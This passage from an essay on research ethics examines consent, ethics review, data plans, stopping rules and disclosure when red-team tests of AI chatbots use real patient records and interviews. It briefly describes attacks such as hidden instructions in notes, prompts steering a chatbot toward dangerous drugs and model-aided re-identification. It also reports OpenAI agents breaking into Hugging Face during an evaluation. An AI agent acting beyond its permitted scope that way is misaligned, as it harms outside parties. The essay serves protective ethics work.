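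Parliament's two lead negotiators disagree as well. Aura Salla follows the OECD's broad definition of research and development, while Marina Kaljurand would limit research to independent work in the public interest. Under Kaljurand's version, a company's private product test would be unlikely to count as research, but a university workshop should still qualify.

Wyber represents universities, libraries and researchers, and argues that a clear definition would be better than leaving courts to decide case by case. That is reasonable, but a clear definition could also give companies a convenient label for ordinary product testing. Science Europe's *Position Statement Digital Omnibus*, published on 27 November 2026, suggests a way to reduce this risk. The association wants lawmakers to define research by its methods, not its expected contribution to innovation, and to include studies that repeat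 earlier work. Including those studies would help testers who rerun a published attack on a newer model.

### The UK's broader wording

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 already defines scientific research as any research that can "reasonably" be described as scientific, whether public or private, commercial or not. Researchers must still use anonymous data if it would serve the purpose, and avoid causing people substantial damage or distress.

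A company in London could therefore classify a well-designed red-team study as scientific research more easily than a company in Paris could under the EDPB's draft. The London company would still struggle to justify that classification for routine work such as grading a chatbot's use of emojis.

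## Whose consent is needed to test with a real case?

A hospital can sometimes lawfully test a chatbot on Anna Berg's file without asking her. She might still object if she found out, and other people have reason to object too. Her doctor's professional duties may also be stricter than the law on research.

### Who has a claim

Anna's consent matters most, because the case describes her illness, her work and what she told a nurse in confidence. The doctor and the hospital can agree to take part in a test, but they can't consent for her.

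A porphyria patient's sister also has a claim to be asked, because the disease is inherited and the patient's notes may mention the sister's own attacks. Similarly, a chatbot user can let a company read a conversation but cannot consent for the friend whose breakdown it describes. Testers can rarely ask everyone mentioned, so it is usually easier to delete or replace references to the other people, which seldom spoils the test.

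Some patients cannot consent for themselves, a problem medical journals have long faced. BMJ's *Patient consent and confidentiality* offers a useful model. A parent consents for a child, but a child who understands what publication means must sign as well. If an adult lacks the capacity to decide, BMJ holds that usually nobody else can consent, because a person with power of attorney must act in the patient's interests and publication seldom clearly benefits the patient. By that reasoning, a daughter could not consent to the use of her father's dementia case in a red-team exercise, so the testers should invent a patient. When a patient has died, BMJ asks authors to seek permission from the next of kin as a courtesy.

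Testers sometimes draw on their own experiences. A tester who has had depression can describe it convincingly and can consent to doing so. But a paid tester may feel pressure to share vivid personal details, which the employer then has on record. Organisers should make clear that an invented story is just as acceptable.

### Four kinds of permission

Suppose again that a university workshop wants to use 30 hospital cases, including Anna's, to try to make a chatbot recommend a dangerous drug. The organisers could rely on specific consent, broad consent, an opt-out or a committee's waiver.

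Specific consent covers one study. Under the Common Rule, researchers must describe the study's purpose and procedures, its foreseeable risks and how far they will keep the records confidential (Department of Health and Human Services, 2021). They must also say that refusing carries no penalty and that participants can withdraw. They must disclose if they might remove the identifiers and reuse the data in later studies without asking again. For the workshop, Anna should also learn which AI companies would receive her case and how long they might keep it.

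Broad consent covers studies that nobody has planned yet. The form describes the kinds of research allowed and the kinds of institutions that may do it, and it can allow indefinite storage. It must normally warn people that they will not hear about individual studies and might have refused some of them. The description must also be clear enough that a reasonable person would expect the research that follows. "Research to improve patient care" probably would not lead Anna to expect an attack on a commercial chatbot, but "tests of AI systems, including systems run by outside companies" might.

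With an opt-out, an organisation uses the data unless the person objects, as OpenAI does with its default training setting. The hospital could write to all 30 patients and leave out anyone who refused. If nobody replied, the organisers could not tell whether the patients approved or had thrown the letter away.

An ethics committee can also waive consent, in which case Anna has no say and may never hear about the workshop.

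### The conditions for a waiver

The committee must find that a study meets five conditions and record its reasons. The workshop would struggle with several of them if it sent the original cases to an outside AI company:

| Condition for a waiver | Applied to Anna's case |
|---|---|
| The research poses no more than minimal risk | Doubtful, because her illness is rare and the company may keep a flagged prompt for years |
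| Researchers could not practicably do it without the waiver | Probably not met, because the hospital can contact 30 patients |
| If the data is identifiable, researchers could not practicably use a version that is not | Not met, because a test of drug safety does not need her name, town or school |
| The waiver will not harm the patients' rights and welfare | Doubtful if the case includes what she told the nurse in confidence |
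| Where appropriate, patients will receive further information afterwards | Easy to meet, since the hospital could write to her after the workshop |

The memorisation study by Ronaghi and colleagues had a much better case for the waiver it received from Stanford's committee. Contacting 26,948 patients would have been very difficult, the researchers needed real names to test whether a model linked them to diagnoses, and the notes stayed in a controlled computing environment. Because the notes were sensitive, whether the risk was minimal still depended on a judgement about the safeguards.

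The Congressional Research Service (2026) describes the main conditions the same way, so they appear not to have changed since 2021. A committee also cannot waive consent for someone who has already refused broad consent. According to Bloomberg Law's *SACHRP Releases Guidance on Broad Consent Under Revised Common Rule*, the regulation does not define a refusal or settle whether silence counts as one. The rule protects people who say no, but it also gives a hospital a reason not to ask, because the committee can still grant a waiver for Anna if she was never asked.

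### The Anthropic Interviewer dispute

Even when people consent, they may later disagree about what they agreed to. When Anthropic published its 1,250 interviews with professionals, it said it was releasing them "with participant consent". Li, who linked several of the scientists' transcripts to published work, argued that participants could reasonably have expected to remain anonymous.

Her main evidence is the interviewer's script for the general workforce, which included the promise that "anything you share won't be personally attributed to you". She also points out that Anthropic had not published the full consent process. She asked the company to tell the participants about the risk and ask for their consent again.

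Anthropic replied that participants had agreed to the public release of their raw transcripts, and that it had advised them not to share identifying information if they wanted to stay anonymous. It regarded the redaction as only a courtesy. Anthropic also changed the dataset's description to clarify that consent covered raw transcripts, but Li reports no further action as of 8 January 2026. A spokesperson later gave a similar account in Northeastern University's *Anthropic’s ‘anonymous’ interviews cracked by professor with an LLM* (2026), adding that Anthropic follows rigorous de-identification procedures in research where people expect anonymity.

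Anthropic has a fair point about publication. If it told participants that anyone could read the raw transcripts, they had much clearer notice than most chatbot users or hospital patients get. Li's quotation comes from the general workforce script, but the people she linked to papers were scientists, who may have heard a different introduction.

But Li has the better argument about anonymity. Many people would take "won't be personally attributed to you" to mean that readers could not find out who they were, even though Anthropic could literally keep the promise by leaving out names. The advice to avoid identifying details was also hard to follow, because a scientist who fully answered the interviewer's questions about a recent project would often have identified it.

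The participants therefore probably consented to publication without understanding how easily someone could identify them. A company of Anthropic's size could have asked all 1,250 again without much effort, and their answers would have been better evidence of what they had understood than anything either side has offered.

Anthropic's later interview terms are more explicit in some respects. They let Anthropic publish de-identified responses and share participants' data with selected outsiders, including researchers and journalists. This resembles broad consent, since participants accept a range of later uses without knowing who will read their answers. Anthropic exposed less data in a pilot with outside researchers, keeping the raw conversations on its own servers and giving the researchers only grouped results.

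### What a person needs to understand

Even if participants don't know how a re-identification attack works, they need to know that a stranger using a model with web search may be able to name them, that people who already know them may be able to do so without searching, and that nobody can take back a dataset once it is public. The Common Rule requires researchers to describe "reasonably foreseeable risks", and in late 2026 re-identification is a foreseeable risk for anyone who publishes detailed interviews or cases.

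The risk can also grow after the person has agreed. Anna's case may become easier to recognise if she later gives a newspaper interview about living with porphyria. People can still consent to an uncertain risk, as patients do when they agree to new treatments whose risks doctors don't fully know. But organisers have to admit the uncertainty. They can say, "We will remove your name, but someone may still identify you, and this may become easier over time." It would not be honest to promise that the data will be anonymous.

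People also find it hard to judge a text they have not seen. Li told Northeastern University that an AI interviewer can draw out information gradually, so people may not realise how much they have shared. A participant who reads the finished transcript can see all the details together. For medical journals, *Protection of Research Participants*, from the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), already requires authors to show an identifiable patient the manuscript and recommends telling patients if it may appear online.

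A red team could do the same before it publishes a real case. It could show Anna the exact prompt, explain who might recognise her and give her a week to decide.

### What lawyers and therapists may share

Professionals bound by confidentiality have duties that apply whether or not a test counts as research. The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, issued in July 2024, says that a lawyer needs a client's informed consent before entering information about the client's case into an AI tool that learns from what users enter. A standard clause in the client's contract is not enough. The opinion concerns lawyers who use AI to serve the client. Red-teaming a chatbot does not serve the client, so it is harder to assume that the client would agree.

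Two months earlier, the American Bar Association's *Confidentiality Obligations of Lawyers Posting to Listservs* (2024), Formal Opinion 511, addressed something closer to a red-team prompt, a lawyer's request for advice on an email discussion list. A lawyer may describe a client's problem as a hypothetical, but needs informed consent if there is a reasonable likelihood that a reader could "then or later" work out who the client is or what situation is involved. The duty continues after the case ends, and it covers "war stories" that lawyers tell only to entertain colleagues.

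The American Bar Association is less strict about a private consultation with one outside lawyer than about a post to a discussion list. In a consultation, the client's lawyer can choose the other lawyer, check for conflicts of interest and expect confidentiality, and the conversation is meant to help the client. On a discussion list, the lawyer doesn't know who is reading or what they will do with the information. A red-team prompt is more like a post to the list, because engineers, graders and readers of a published dataset may all see it. A contract can limit who reads the prompt, but the test still does not help the client.

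ABA opinions are advisory, and each state sets its own rules for lawyers. Still, "then or later" is a good standard for any red-team case because it covers information that may appear after the test.

American psychologists have a somewhat looser rule for teaching and writing. Their ethics code allows them to use a client's story in public if they have written consent or legal authorisation, or if they just take reasonable steps to disguise the client. When they consult colleagues, they must not share details that could reasonably identify a client unless the client has agreed or the disclosure is unavoidable. The Society of Addiction Psychology (2025) reported that a task force was still revising the code, so these rules may change.

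Therapists have also had to decide when to ask patients for consent. *Clinical Case Studies in Psychoanalytic and Psychodynamic Treatment* recommends asking before treatment starts or after it ends, preferably not during it. It describes how the psychoanalyst Robert Stoller let a patient he called Belle review every draft of his book about her. It also cites a worry that strict rules may discourage clinicians from reporting ordinary findings. Red-teaming could likewise lose what therapists know about how a chatbot might harm someone in crisis, but a therapist can usually contribute that knowledge through an invented client.

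### Why medical journals distrust disguise

Medical journals are stricter, at least when a case describes one recognisable patient. ICMJE requires consent if there is any doubt that the patient will stay anonymous. *Writing a Case Report or Case Series* notes that a patient who consents to treatment, or even to research, has not necessarily agreed to publication. *Consent and confidentiality in publishing* (2008) quotes a stricter rule from the UK's General Medical Council, which required doctors to get express consent before publishing a case study, whether or not they thought anyone could identify the patient. The council may have replaced that rule since.

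Changing Anna's age and job may not remove the need for her consent. A medical society that wanted to post a "case of the month" on its website proposed changing details such as age, occupation or gender instead of asking every patient for consent. The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journal editors, rejected the plan and advised the society to get consent and leave the facts unchanged.

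Some journals have been less strict. *Case Reports and Confidentiality* (Wilkinson, Fahy and colleagues, 1995) quotes the *British Journal of Psychiatry*'s 1994 rules, which allowed authors to change personal details if the report remained accurate, but still required the patient's consent. ICMJE now asks authors who alter identifying details to confirm that the changes do not distort the scientific meaning.

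Journals object partly because doctors learn from case reports. If an author turns a factory worker into a teacher, a reader may miss a link between the illness and a chemical at work. This objection is weaker for red-teaming, where the tester wants to learn about the chatbot, not porphyria. If the altered test case is clearly labelled, nobody should mistake it for medical evidence. The privacy objection still applies, because people close to Anna may recognise her anyway.

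### A case retold from memory

At the Stanford event, clinicians could write prompts based on patients they remembered. HIPAA protects both written and spoken identifiable health information, and a doctor's duty of confidentiality also covers what she remembers. It therefore matters whether a prompt uses the doctor's general knowledge or one patient's story.

| What the doctor types | Is Anna's consent needed? |
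|---|---|
| "Which sleeping pills are unsafe in acute intermittent porphyria?" | No, because any specialist could ask this |
| "A woman with porphyria cannot sleep. What can she take?" | Usually not, but the doctor should take care if readers know her name and she has only one such patient |
| "A 41-year-old shop assistant with porphyria cannot sleep and has not told her employer" | It depends on how much of the story is still Anna's and who will read it; for a public dataset, the doctor should ask or invent a new story |
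| "A 34-year-old teacher with porphyria was in hospital in March and has not told her school" | Yes, unless the hospital has another lawful basis and the test stays inside it |

The doctor's name can do as much to identify the patient as the details of the case. The American Bar Association warns that a general question may reveal a client when readers know the lawyer's other clients or work in the same small legal community. A list of workshop participants has a similar effect if it shows that one of them treats porphyria at Harwick's hospital.

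If the doctor does need consent, she should preferably not ask for it herself. Anna may worry that refusing will affect her care, especially during treatment. A research nurse who is not treating Anna could show her the prompt and tell her that the doctor will not learn who refused. Writing the prompt about someone else would usually take less time.

### Using records without asking

The case for using records without individual consent starts with the fact that patients receive treatments doctors developed by studying earlier patients. Nigam Shah, a professor of medicine at Stanford, concludes in Stanford HAI's *De-Identifying Medical Patient Data Doesn’t Protect Our Privacy* (2021) that anyone who wants to benefit from other people's data has "a duty to also share my own". He compares research with a doctor sending a patient's full record to a physiotherapist, which few patients mind.

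This argument is most convincing for a hospital that tests a chatbot before using it on its own patients. The test may one day protect Anna herself, and the hospital can keep her record as private as it does during treatment, which is the standard Shah wants for research. The argument is less convincing for an AI company's product test. Some patients would benefit from a safer product, but the company would also profit, and Anna may never use it.

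Another argument is that refusals can distort the results. Suppose a chatbot gives unsafe advice in 20 of 100 cases that involve addiction. If only 30 of those patients consent, and they tend to have simpler histories, the testers might find three failures and estimate a failure rate of 10% instead of 20%. The people the chatbot serves worst would then be missing from the evidence. This is a serious problem for an evaluation that estimates how often a model fails, but it matters less in most red-teaming, where a single dangerous answer is worth reporting even if the sample is unrepresentative.

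Finally, asking for consent may be impracticable. Some patients have died or moved, and a study of memorisation may need tens of thousands of records. This is seldom a valid reason not to ask when a workshop uses only 30 cases.

Those who want individual consent argue that people should control what others do with their secrets, even when the risk is small. Anna might agree to help a university but not a company, or to share her diagnosis but not her fear of losing her job. A waiver removes that choice and can damage trust if she finds out later. Shah himself notes that confidentiality encourages patients to speak honestly with their doctors.

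Red-teamers are also more likely to pick patients with rare diseases, who are easier to recognise. These few patients therefore carry most of the risk of testing that benefits millions of chatbot users. The Department of Health and Human Services requires ethics committees to check that researchers choose their subjects equitably, which is a good reason to ask why a test needs these patients in particular.

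The arguments for using records without consent are strongest when the study is large, stays in a closed environment and could not work with invented patients. Red-team exercises that send a few striking cases to an outside company have almost none of these features, so they should normally use real cases only with specific consent, if at all.

### The terms on which people share information

Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher who studies technology, offers a way to explain why a lawful use of personal information can still feel wrong. In *Privacy in Context* (2010), she argues that privacy means information should flow by the norms of the setting in which people shared it, not that it must stay secret. She calls this contextual integrity. To judge a flow, she asks whom the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what kind of information it is and on what terms it is shared.

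When Anna told the nurse that her school did not know about her illness, she expected the nurse to use this in her care and keep it confidential. If the nurse tells a physiotherapist on the ward, the recipient changes but the purpose and the duty of confidence stay the same. If a doctor sends the remark to an AI company in a prompt, the recipient, the purpose and the terms all change. Shah's comparison with the physiotherapist therefore fits a closed hospital test much better than a commercial chatbot.

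Nissenbaum argues that a new flow of information can be justified even if it breaks an old norm, provided it serves the purposes of the setting better and treats the people in it fairly. A hospital that checks whether a chatbot would recommend drugs that are dangerous for porphyria patients is serving the purpose of health care, so it may be justified in using Anna's diagnosis without asking her. The same reasoning would not justify using her remark about the school, because the remark adds nothing to a test of drug safety.

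Consent can change how information may be shared, but only on behalf of the person who gives it. Anna can agree to let an AI company read about her own illness. She cannot consent for her sister, who confided in her, so the sister's attacks should stay out of the prompt even if Anna signs a form.

The theory gives less guidance on consumer chatbots, because people have not yet settled the norms. Some users treat a chatbot like a diary or a therapist, while under the company's terms their conversations are partly material for improving a product. If norms followed common practice, a company could make human review acceptable by doing it for long enough, so it is fairer to start from what users reasonably believe when they type.

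## What should red-teaming borrow from research ethics?

Anna Berg can agree to a test or refuse only if someone asks her. Either way, the testers must decide who may read her case, when to stop using it and what to do if it leaks. Medical researchers have had written codes of ethics since the 1940s, and many of their protections for people would suit red-teaming with some changes.

### The Belmont and Menlo principles

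In 1974 a US law created a national commission to identify the principles behind ethical research on people. The commission published its Belmont Report in 1979 (HHS, *Read the Belmont Report*). The report's first principle, respect for persons, means letting people decide for themselves and protecting those who can't. Beneficence means doing no harm and seeking the most benefit for the least risk. Justice means sharing the burdens and benefits of research fairly. As one example of injustice, the commission cited nineteenth-century medical research, in which poor ward patients bore most of the burdens and private patients got most of the benefits.

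Respect for persons is a reason to ask people for consent before using their data, and to tell them a good deal first. The Belmont Report suggests telling them what a "reasonable volunteer" would want to know, because someone who takes a risk for other people's benefit may want to know much more than a patient who needs treatment. Beneficence starts with asking whether a study needs human subjects at all, and many red teams could answer that theirs doesn't. On justice, the report warns against choosing people for their easy availability. Doctors who join a red-team exercise will tend to do this by using their own hospital's patients, because those are the files they can open.

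The commission also considered studies that would fail if participants were told everything about the research. An AI company might argue, for example, that users would write differently if they knew who read their chats. The commission accepted incomplete disclosure only if the study truly needed it, any undisclosed risks were minimal, and the researchers had an adequate plan to tell participants afterwards where appropriate. It did not accept inconvenience to the researchers as a reason to withhold information.

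These principles assume that researchers deal directly with the people they study, but a red-teamer may never meet anyone described in the prompts. *The Menlo Report* (Dittrich, Kenneally and colleagues, 2012), funded by the US Department of Homeland Security, adapts the principles to computing research. It adds a fourth, respect for law and public interest, under which researchers obey the law, are open about their methods and results, and answer for what they do. It also covers anyone the research could harm, including people who are not its subjects, so it would cover Anna's sister if the notes mention her.

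Research ethics also covers harm to people with no connection to the study. Dittrich and colleagues give the example of malicious software that escapes from a researcher's machine and infects other people's computers. AI tests can harm outsiders too. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) reports that in July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

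Red-teamers should be more careful with another idea in *The Menlo Report*, that a network's owner may sometimes consent for its customers when researchers can't practicably ask them. This makes some sense for a study of internet traffic from millions of people. But a chatbot company can ask all its users with a message on the screen, and if it consented for them, it would be approving its own test.

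Experts disagree about how well the older principles suit AI. *Looking before we leap* (2022), a study of ethics committees by Britain's Ada Lovelace Institute, concludes that the principles are a poor fit and calls for a "Belmont 2.0". *Ethics Review of AI research* (Kerasidou, Melham and colleagues, 2025) describes a University of Oxford workshop whose participants generally agreed that the principles still apply but wanted more flexible procedures. The Oxford view seems closer to the truth for red-teaming. Anna should have a say for the same reasons as any other patient, but a committee that meets once a month cannot approve prompts that testers make up on the spot.

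### Review that matches the risk

Ethics committees are a natural choice to review red-team exercises, but their record on AI is mixed. The Ada Lovelace Institute reviewed earlier studies, held workshops with 42 people from public and private research institutions, and interviewed eight experts. It found that committee members are often unpaid volunteers who may lack the time or training to assess AI projects. Committees usually review a project only once, before it begins, and many guidelines exempt projects that reuse existing data. Some very questionable work has passed review, including software that claimed to identify gay people from images. Dittrich and colleagues had warned ten years earlier that committees with little computing expertise might wrongly exempt risky projects.

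The Oxford participants worried that review may be too slow for AI tools that change during a project, and that committees would be needlessly strict whenever a proposal mentioned AI. Both studies draw heavily on the opinions of researchers and committee members, so they are better evidence of what can go wrong than of how often it does.

A red team can avoid most of the delay if the level of review depends on the material, as in this proposal:

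| Material | Who reviews it |
|---|---|
| Invented cases | The organiser |
| Altered or composite cases | A colleague who already knows the original patients |
| Real cases that stay in a closed environment | The hospital's privacy officer, with a short check by the ethics committee's staff |
| Real cases that go to an outside company or the public | The full committee, with advice from an AI specialist |
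| Any attempt to identify people | The full committee, before the test and again before publication |

Most exercises would then never reach a full committee. For the rest, the committee could approve the sources of the cases and the limits on their use, and let testers change their prompts freely within those limits. Oxford is setting up a panel of AI specialists to advise its committees, and is considering "rolling review" for projects likely to change.

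The Ada Lovelace Institute suggests a second review, before publication, for high-risk AI research. This suits red-teaming well because nobody can know in advance what a model will produce. For example, a committee might approve the use of redacted patient notes that look harmless, and the model might then search the web and name one of the patients.

Reviewers would also have to adapt their existing forms. The MRCT Center's *Framework for Review of Clinical Research Involving AI* (2025), from a US clinical trials centre, guides committees through seven questions, starting with whether the work is research and involves people, and ending with whether it poses more than minimal risk. The third question distinguishes AI that helps run a study, for example by transcribing interviews, from AI that serves as the treatment or helps doctors choose one. A red-team test on old notes fits neither category,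 since nobody will act on the answers. But the framework tells reviewers to check the terms on which an organisation collected its data and whether combining datasets could identify someone. A committee that checks these things in Anna's case should be less likely to exempt it just because her name is missing.

Most American companies do not need an ethics committee's approval for their own red-teaming. Some have committees anyway, but the Ada Lovelace Institute found that many keep their procedures and decisions secret and bind outside experts to strict confidentiality agreements. Hospitals have some leverage because they can refuse to buy a chatbot unless the company explains whether it tests on real cases and who approves their use.

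### A written data plan

A data plan for a red-team exercise could fit on one page. It would state where the cases come from, who gave permission, which companies will receive them, who may read them, when each copy will be deleted and what the team will publish. The best-known guidance for red teams doesn't call for such a plan.

In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), Feffer, Sinha and colleagues examined six exercises, including tests of GPT-4 and Claude, and wrote a bank of questions for organisers. The questions cover the model version, the team's make-up, the instructions, the cost and who may see the reports. None covers whose data goes into the prompts, whether those people agreed or how long anyone will keep the logs. The question about whether others could reproduce the exercise may even encourage organisers to publish prompts without checking where they came from.

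Balazadeh and colleagues used these questions to plan their workshop for clinicians, and published their answers. They said they would release the materials so that others could repeat the workshop, and they printed prompts in an appendix. One prompt describes a 40-year-old woman who loses consciousness just before landing on long flights. She may be invented or a real patient, and the question bank did not require the organisers to say which.

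NIST's 2024 profile of generative AI risks advises organisations to verify where their test data came from, to consider anonymising it, and to let human subjects withdraw consent to future uses of their data. It also recommends red-teaming to check whether a model reveals personal information. But its passage on setting up a red team is mainly about the testers' expertise and backgrounds. A red-team organiser would have to connect these separate pieces of advice to see that they also apply to a patient whose case a tester types into the model.

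A plan can say which sources testers may use, even though it cannot list the prompts in advance, because good testers follow up whatever surprises them. At a workshop for clinicians, the rule might be "use the notes we supply or invent a patient, and ask the organiser before you use one you remember". The plan should also state a purpose, since Dittrich and colleagues hold that consent to one use of data does not carry over to others. If Anna agreed to a safety test, the company would have to ask her again before training a model on her case.

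Deletion dates are harder to choose. Dittrich and colleagues want researchers to destroy risky records once a project has ended and others have had a reasonable time to check the results. Balazadeh and colleagues reran the faults found at the clinicians' workshop on the same models two to four months later, and 27 of 37 attempts reproduced the fault. This suggests that prompts keep much of their value for a few months, but about a quarter of the attempts had already failed by then, which is a reason to delete real cases after months rather than years.

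### Credentialed access

MIMIC, the collection of hospital records used in several of the studies above, shows how to control who reads real cases. Researchers first complete a course on research with human subjects. They then apply for approval, which may take several business days, and students and postdocs must name a supervisor as a reference. Finally, researchers sign a data use agreement. Under the current version from PhysioNet, which distributes the records, they may not share their access and may use the data only for scientific research. Their duties continue after the agreement ends.

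In a red-team exercise, the same rules would have to cover everyone who can open a real case, including the graders and the engineers who maintain the log. This would be impractical at a public event with hundreds of volunteers who sign up on the day. Organisers could instead give volunteers invented cases, then ask a few approved testers to repeat the most successful attacks on real ones.

Some of PhysioNet's terms would suit red-teaming badly. A company's private product test may not count as scientific research, so a red team would need its own wording. PhysioNet also requires researchers to share the code behind their publications openly. Openness helps others check a statistical analysis, but it could be dangerous if the code is an attack that still works on chatbots that hospitals use.

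An agreement also depends on people keeping their word. It gives a careless grader a reason to be careful, but it cannot stop a dishonest one from photographing the screen. A doctor could follow every rule about files and still type in Anna's story from memory, so the training should cover remembered cases. An AI model used as an automated attacker cannot take responsibility for what it does with a note. The person who starts the attack should therefore sign for every system the software may contact.

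### Limits on re-identification

PhysioNet forbids researchers from trying to identify any person or institution in its restricted data. Red teams should normally have the same rule. A grader who thinks she recognises a patient should stop reading and tell the organiser, without looking the person up. The organisers should also turn off a model's web search unless the test needs it, since the model might find the patient's name without being told to.

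This rule would prevent one valuable kind of test, in which a hospital checks whether a chatbot can identify people from redacted notes. To find out, the hospital has to let someone try, and if careful testers never do, only attackers will know whether the chatbot can do it.

However, an exception can be narrow. In Sweeney and colleagues' study, one group guessed the names and another, which had the true names, checked the guesses. A red team could divide the work the same way. Where possible, it should use people who have agreed to the attempt. It should publish only the number of correct matches and delete all the guessed names, right or wrong, after scoring them.

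A hospital could reasonably test a model on volunteers' redacted notes, even though volunteers would not be typical patients. If the model can name 10 of 30 volunteers, the hospital has a good reason not to publish other patients' notes, even without knowing the exact rate for those patients.

### When to stop

Researchers who run clinical trials often agree in advance on results that would make them stop, such as too many deaths among patients taking a new drug. *The Menlo Report* says an ethics committee can halt computing research after a serious adverse event, although it is unclear what would count as one.

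Red-teamers need a different kind of rule, because they are looking for dangerous answers from the chatbot. If the chatbot recommends a drug that would have harmed Anna, nobody has taken it and the test can continue. The testers should stop when the test itself may hurt someone, for example if a patient's name turns up in notes the team thought were clean, a case goes to the wrong company, or an AI agent starts working on a computer outside the test.

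An automated attack can send thousands of prompts overnight, before anyone notices a problem. The software should therefore have a fixed limit on attempts and stop automatically when it detects what looks like a medical record number. This would cause some false alarms, for example when a laboratory result resembles a record number, but an interrupted test is easy to restart.

Testers who stop may also miss a worse fault that they would have found later. They can reduce this risk by halting only the work on real cases and continuing with invented ones. The person who decides whether to stop should not be someone whose success depends on how many faults the team finds.

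Teams should also stop using real cases once they have learned what they need, since each additional case exposes another patient without changing the decision.

### Reporting what went wrong

A red team reports the model's faults to the developer, but it should also report leaks of test data to the hospital's privacy officer, and perhaps to the patient. Teams easily confuse the two. If a chatbot prints a patient's address, someone has to find out whether the address came from the prompt, the model's training data or a connected hospital database, because the testers caused the leak only if it came from the prompt. A team that uses many invented names may also mistake a real one for part of the test.

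Dittrich and colleagues recommend that researchers prepare for unlikely disasters and keep a list of people to contact. If they cannot reach everyone affected, they may still be able to reach a service provider that can limit the damage. For a red team, the list should include someone at each AI company who can find and delete a prompt, since a general customer service address may not be much help outside working hours.

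A red-team report on leaked personal information should say where the information appears without quoting it, since quoting a line with a patient's name sends that name to everyone who receives the report. PhysioNet asks researchers who find an identifying detail to report its location, so a good report might read "row 14 of the grading sheet, second line".

In 2024 NIST noted that no formal channels existed for reporting AI incidents, although several public databases collected them. Its definition of an incident includes breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, so a leaked test log could qualify. Public reports would help other teams avoid the same mistake, but the description of a small leak might identify the patient involved. A report that "a hospital in Harwick exposed a porphyria case" would be worse than no report. A team can instead report that a grader downloaded a case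 against the rules, which is what other teams can learn from.

### Permission to attack and permission to use a case

Red-teamers have already borrowed several customs from computer security. A professional tester normally gets written permission that says which systems to attack, by what methods and on which dates. Someone who finds a weakness often tells the developer privately and allows time for a repair before publishing, which is called coordinated disclosure. Some companies also promise not to take legal action against testers who follow the company's rules, which is called a safe harbour.

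A red-team test that uses real patient records needs two separate permissions. The AI company can allow attacks on its chatbot, but it has no authority over the records. The hospital can sometimes allow the use of its patients' records, but it cannot authorise an attack on another company's computers. Even if the AI company promises not to sue, a patient or regulator can still complain.

Coordinated disclosure is useful when publicity would help attackers. Dittrich and colleagues point out that criminals may exploit a published weakness faster than developers can fix it. But many medical faults involve no attacker. If an assistant omits blood thinners from its letters, for example, keeping the fault secret for three months protects nobody, so other hospitals that use the assistant should hear about it at once. The testers can describe the fault with an invented patient.

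Feffer and colleagues studied six red-teaming exercises and found that organisers had published examples of harmful behaviour from only three, and that no common standard existed for what to disclose. One organiser had released all 38,961 attacks from an exercise with paid crowdworkers. Such a release helps other researchers a great deal, but if even a few testers had used real people's details, someone would have to check all of that text to find them.

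A serious objection to requiring committee approval for every red-team exercise is that it might drive away independent testers. A large company has lawyers and a privacy office, while a graduate student who wants to test a medical chatbot has neither. A company that disliked criticism could also use patient privacy as an excuse to turn outsiders away.

Research ethics rules would be much less of a barrier to outsiders, such as a student testing a medical chatbot, if they applied only to real cases. The student could invent a patient, follow the company's rules for attacking the chatbot and start the same day. The student would have trouble running a test that needs real patients' records, such as one that checks whether the chatbot has memorised them, but could propose it to a hospital that runs the test on its own computers and returns only the totals. The hospital would then have some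 control over who gets to do this research, so it should publish its reasons when it refuses a proposal.

### A hospital tests an assistant on 200 notes

Suppose a US hospital wants to buy an AI assistant that drafts discharge summaries, the letters that tell a patient's own doctor what happened in hospital and which medicines to continue. The hospital wants to know how often the drafts leave out or invent something important. It also wants to know whether an instruction hidden in a note can mislead the assistant. It plans to use 200 long notes, each about a different patient. Law or published guidance settles some of its choices, and other hospitals could reasonably make the rest differently:

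| Decision | Choice | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Material | 200 real notes, picked at random from last year's discharges, to test ordinary use; invented notes for every attack | Judgement, although HIPAA's minimum-necessary rule favours invented notes where they are enough |
| Preparation | Software removes names, numbers and addresses; a clinician checks that the medical facts are intact | Minimum-necessary rule; the clinician's check is a judgement |
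| Place of processing | The workspace that staff would later use, under the same contract | HIPAA requires a business associate agreement if an outside company processes the notes; using the same workspace is a judgement |
| Reviewers | Clinicians employed by the hospital, with a second reader for 50 of the drafts | Judgement |
| Oversight | The privacy officer approves the plan, and the ethics committee's staff confirm in writing that it is not research | Judgement |
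| Log deletion | Logs and drafts from real notes go 60 days after the final report; totals and invented notes stay | *The Menlo Report* supports destroying risky records; the 60 days are a judgement |
| Publication | Totals and invented examples only | Judgement |
| Response to a leak | Work on real notes stops, and the privacy officer takes charge the same day | *The Menlo Report* recommends planning for such events; the details are a judgement |

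The hospital should try invented notes first, and use the real ones only if the assistant does well. The real notes are useful because they may contain kinds of clutter that no author would think of. A random sample of them also lets the hospital estimate how often the assistant fails in normal use, which it couldn't do if doctors chose the hardest cases.

Two hundred notes are enough to find fairly common faults. If the assistant makes a certain mistake in 2% of notes, the chance that it appears at least once is:

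1 − 0.98^200 ≈ 0.98

With 50 notes, the chance would be only 64%. Even with 200 notes, there would be only an 18% chance of finding a mistake that occurs once in 1,000 notes. The hospital would need thousands more real notes to find such rare mistakes reliably, so it makes more sense to have specialists invent cases that are likely to provoke them.

The hospital can test the assistant on the notes in two stages, starting with 50. If the assistant leaves out an important medicine in 10 of those, the hospital won't buy it in that state, so the other 150 notes can stay in the record system. If the vendor later offers a better version, the hospital can test it on the invented notes before using any more real ones.

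The random draw might include Anna's note. It can stay in the sample, because the notes never leave the hospital's protected workspace and removing every patient with a rare illness would make the sample less useful to such patients. The hospital should remove the remark about her school, since the test does not need it. The hospital might still want to know whether the assistant repeats such confidences in letters, but it could test that just as well with an invented remark.

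HIPAA does not require the hospital to ask the 200 patients for permission, as long as the test counts as part of its own operations. The hospital could still announce on its website that it tests new software on past notes, and leave out the notes of anyone who objects. A few objections would hardly affect the results.

Redaction will not make the notes anonymous. If the software misses about two identifiers per note, as the better tools did at Texas Children's Hospital, around 400 identifiers will remain in the set. The hospital should therefore protect the redacted notes as carefully as the originals. Redaction mainly helps here by making a reviewer who glances at a draft less likely to learn whose it is.

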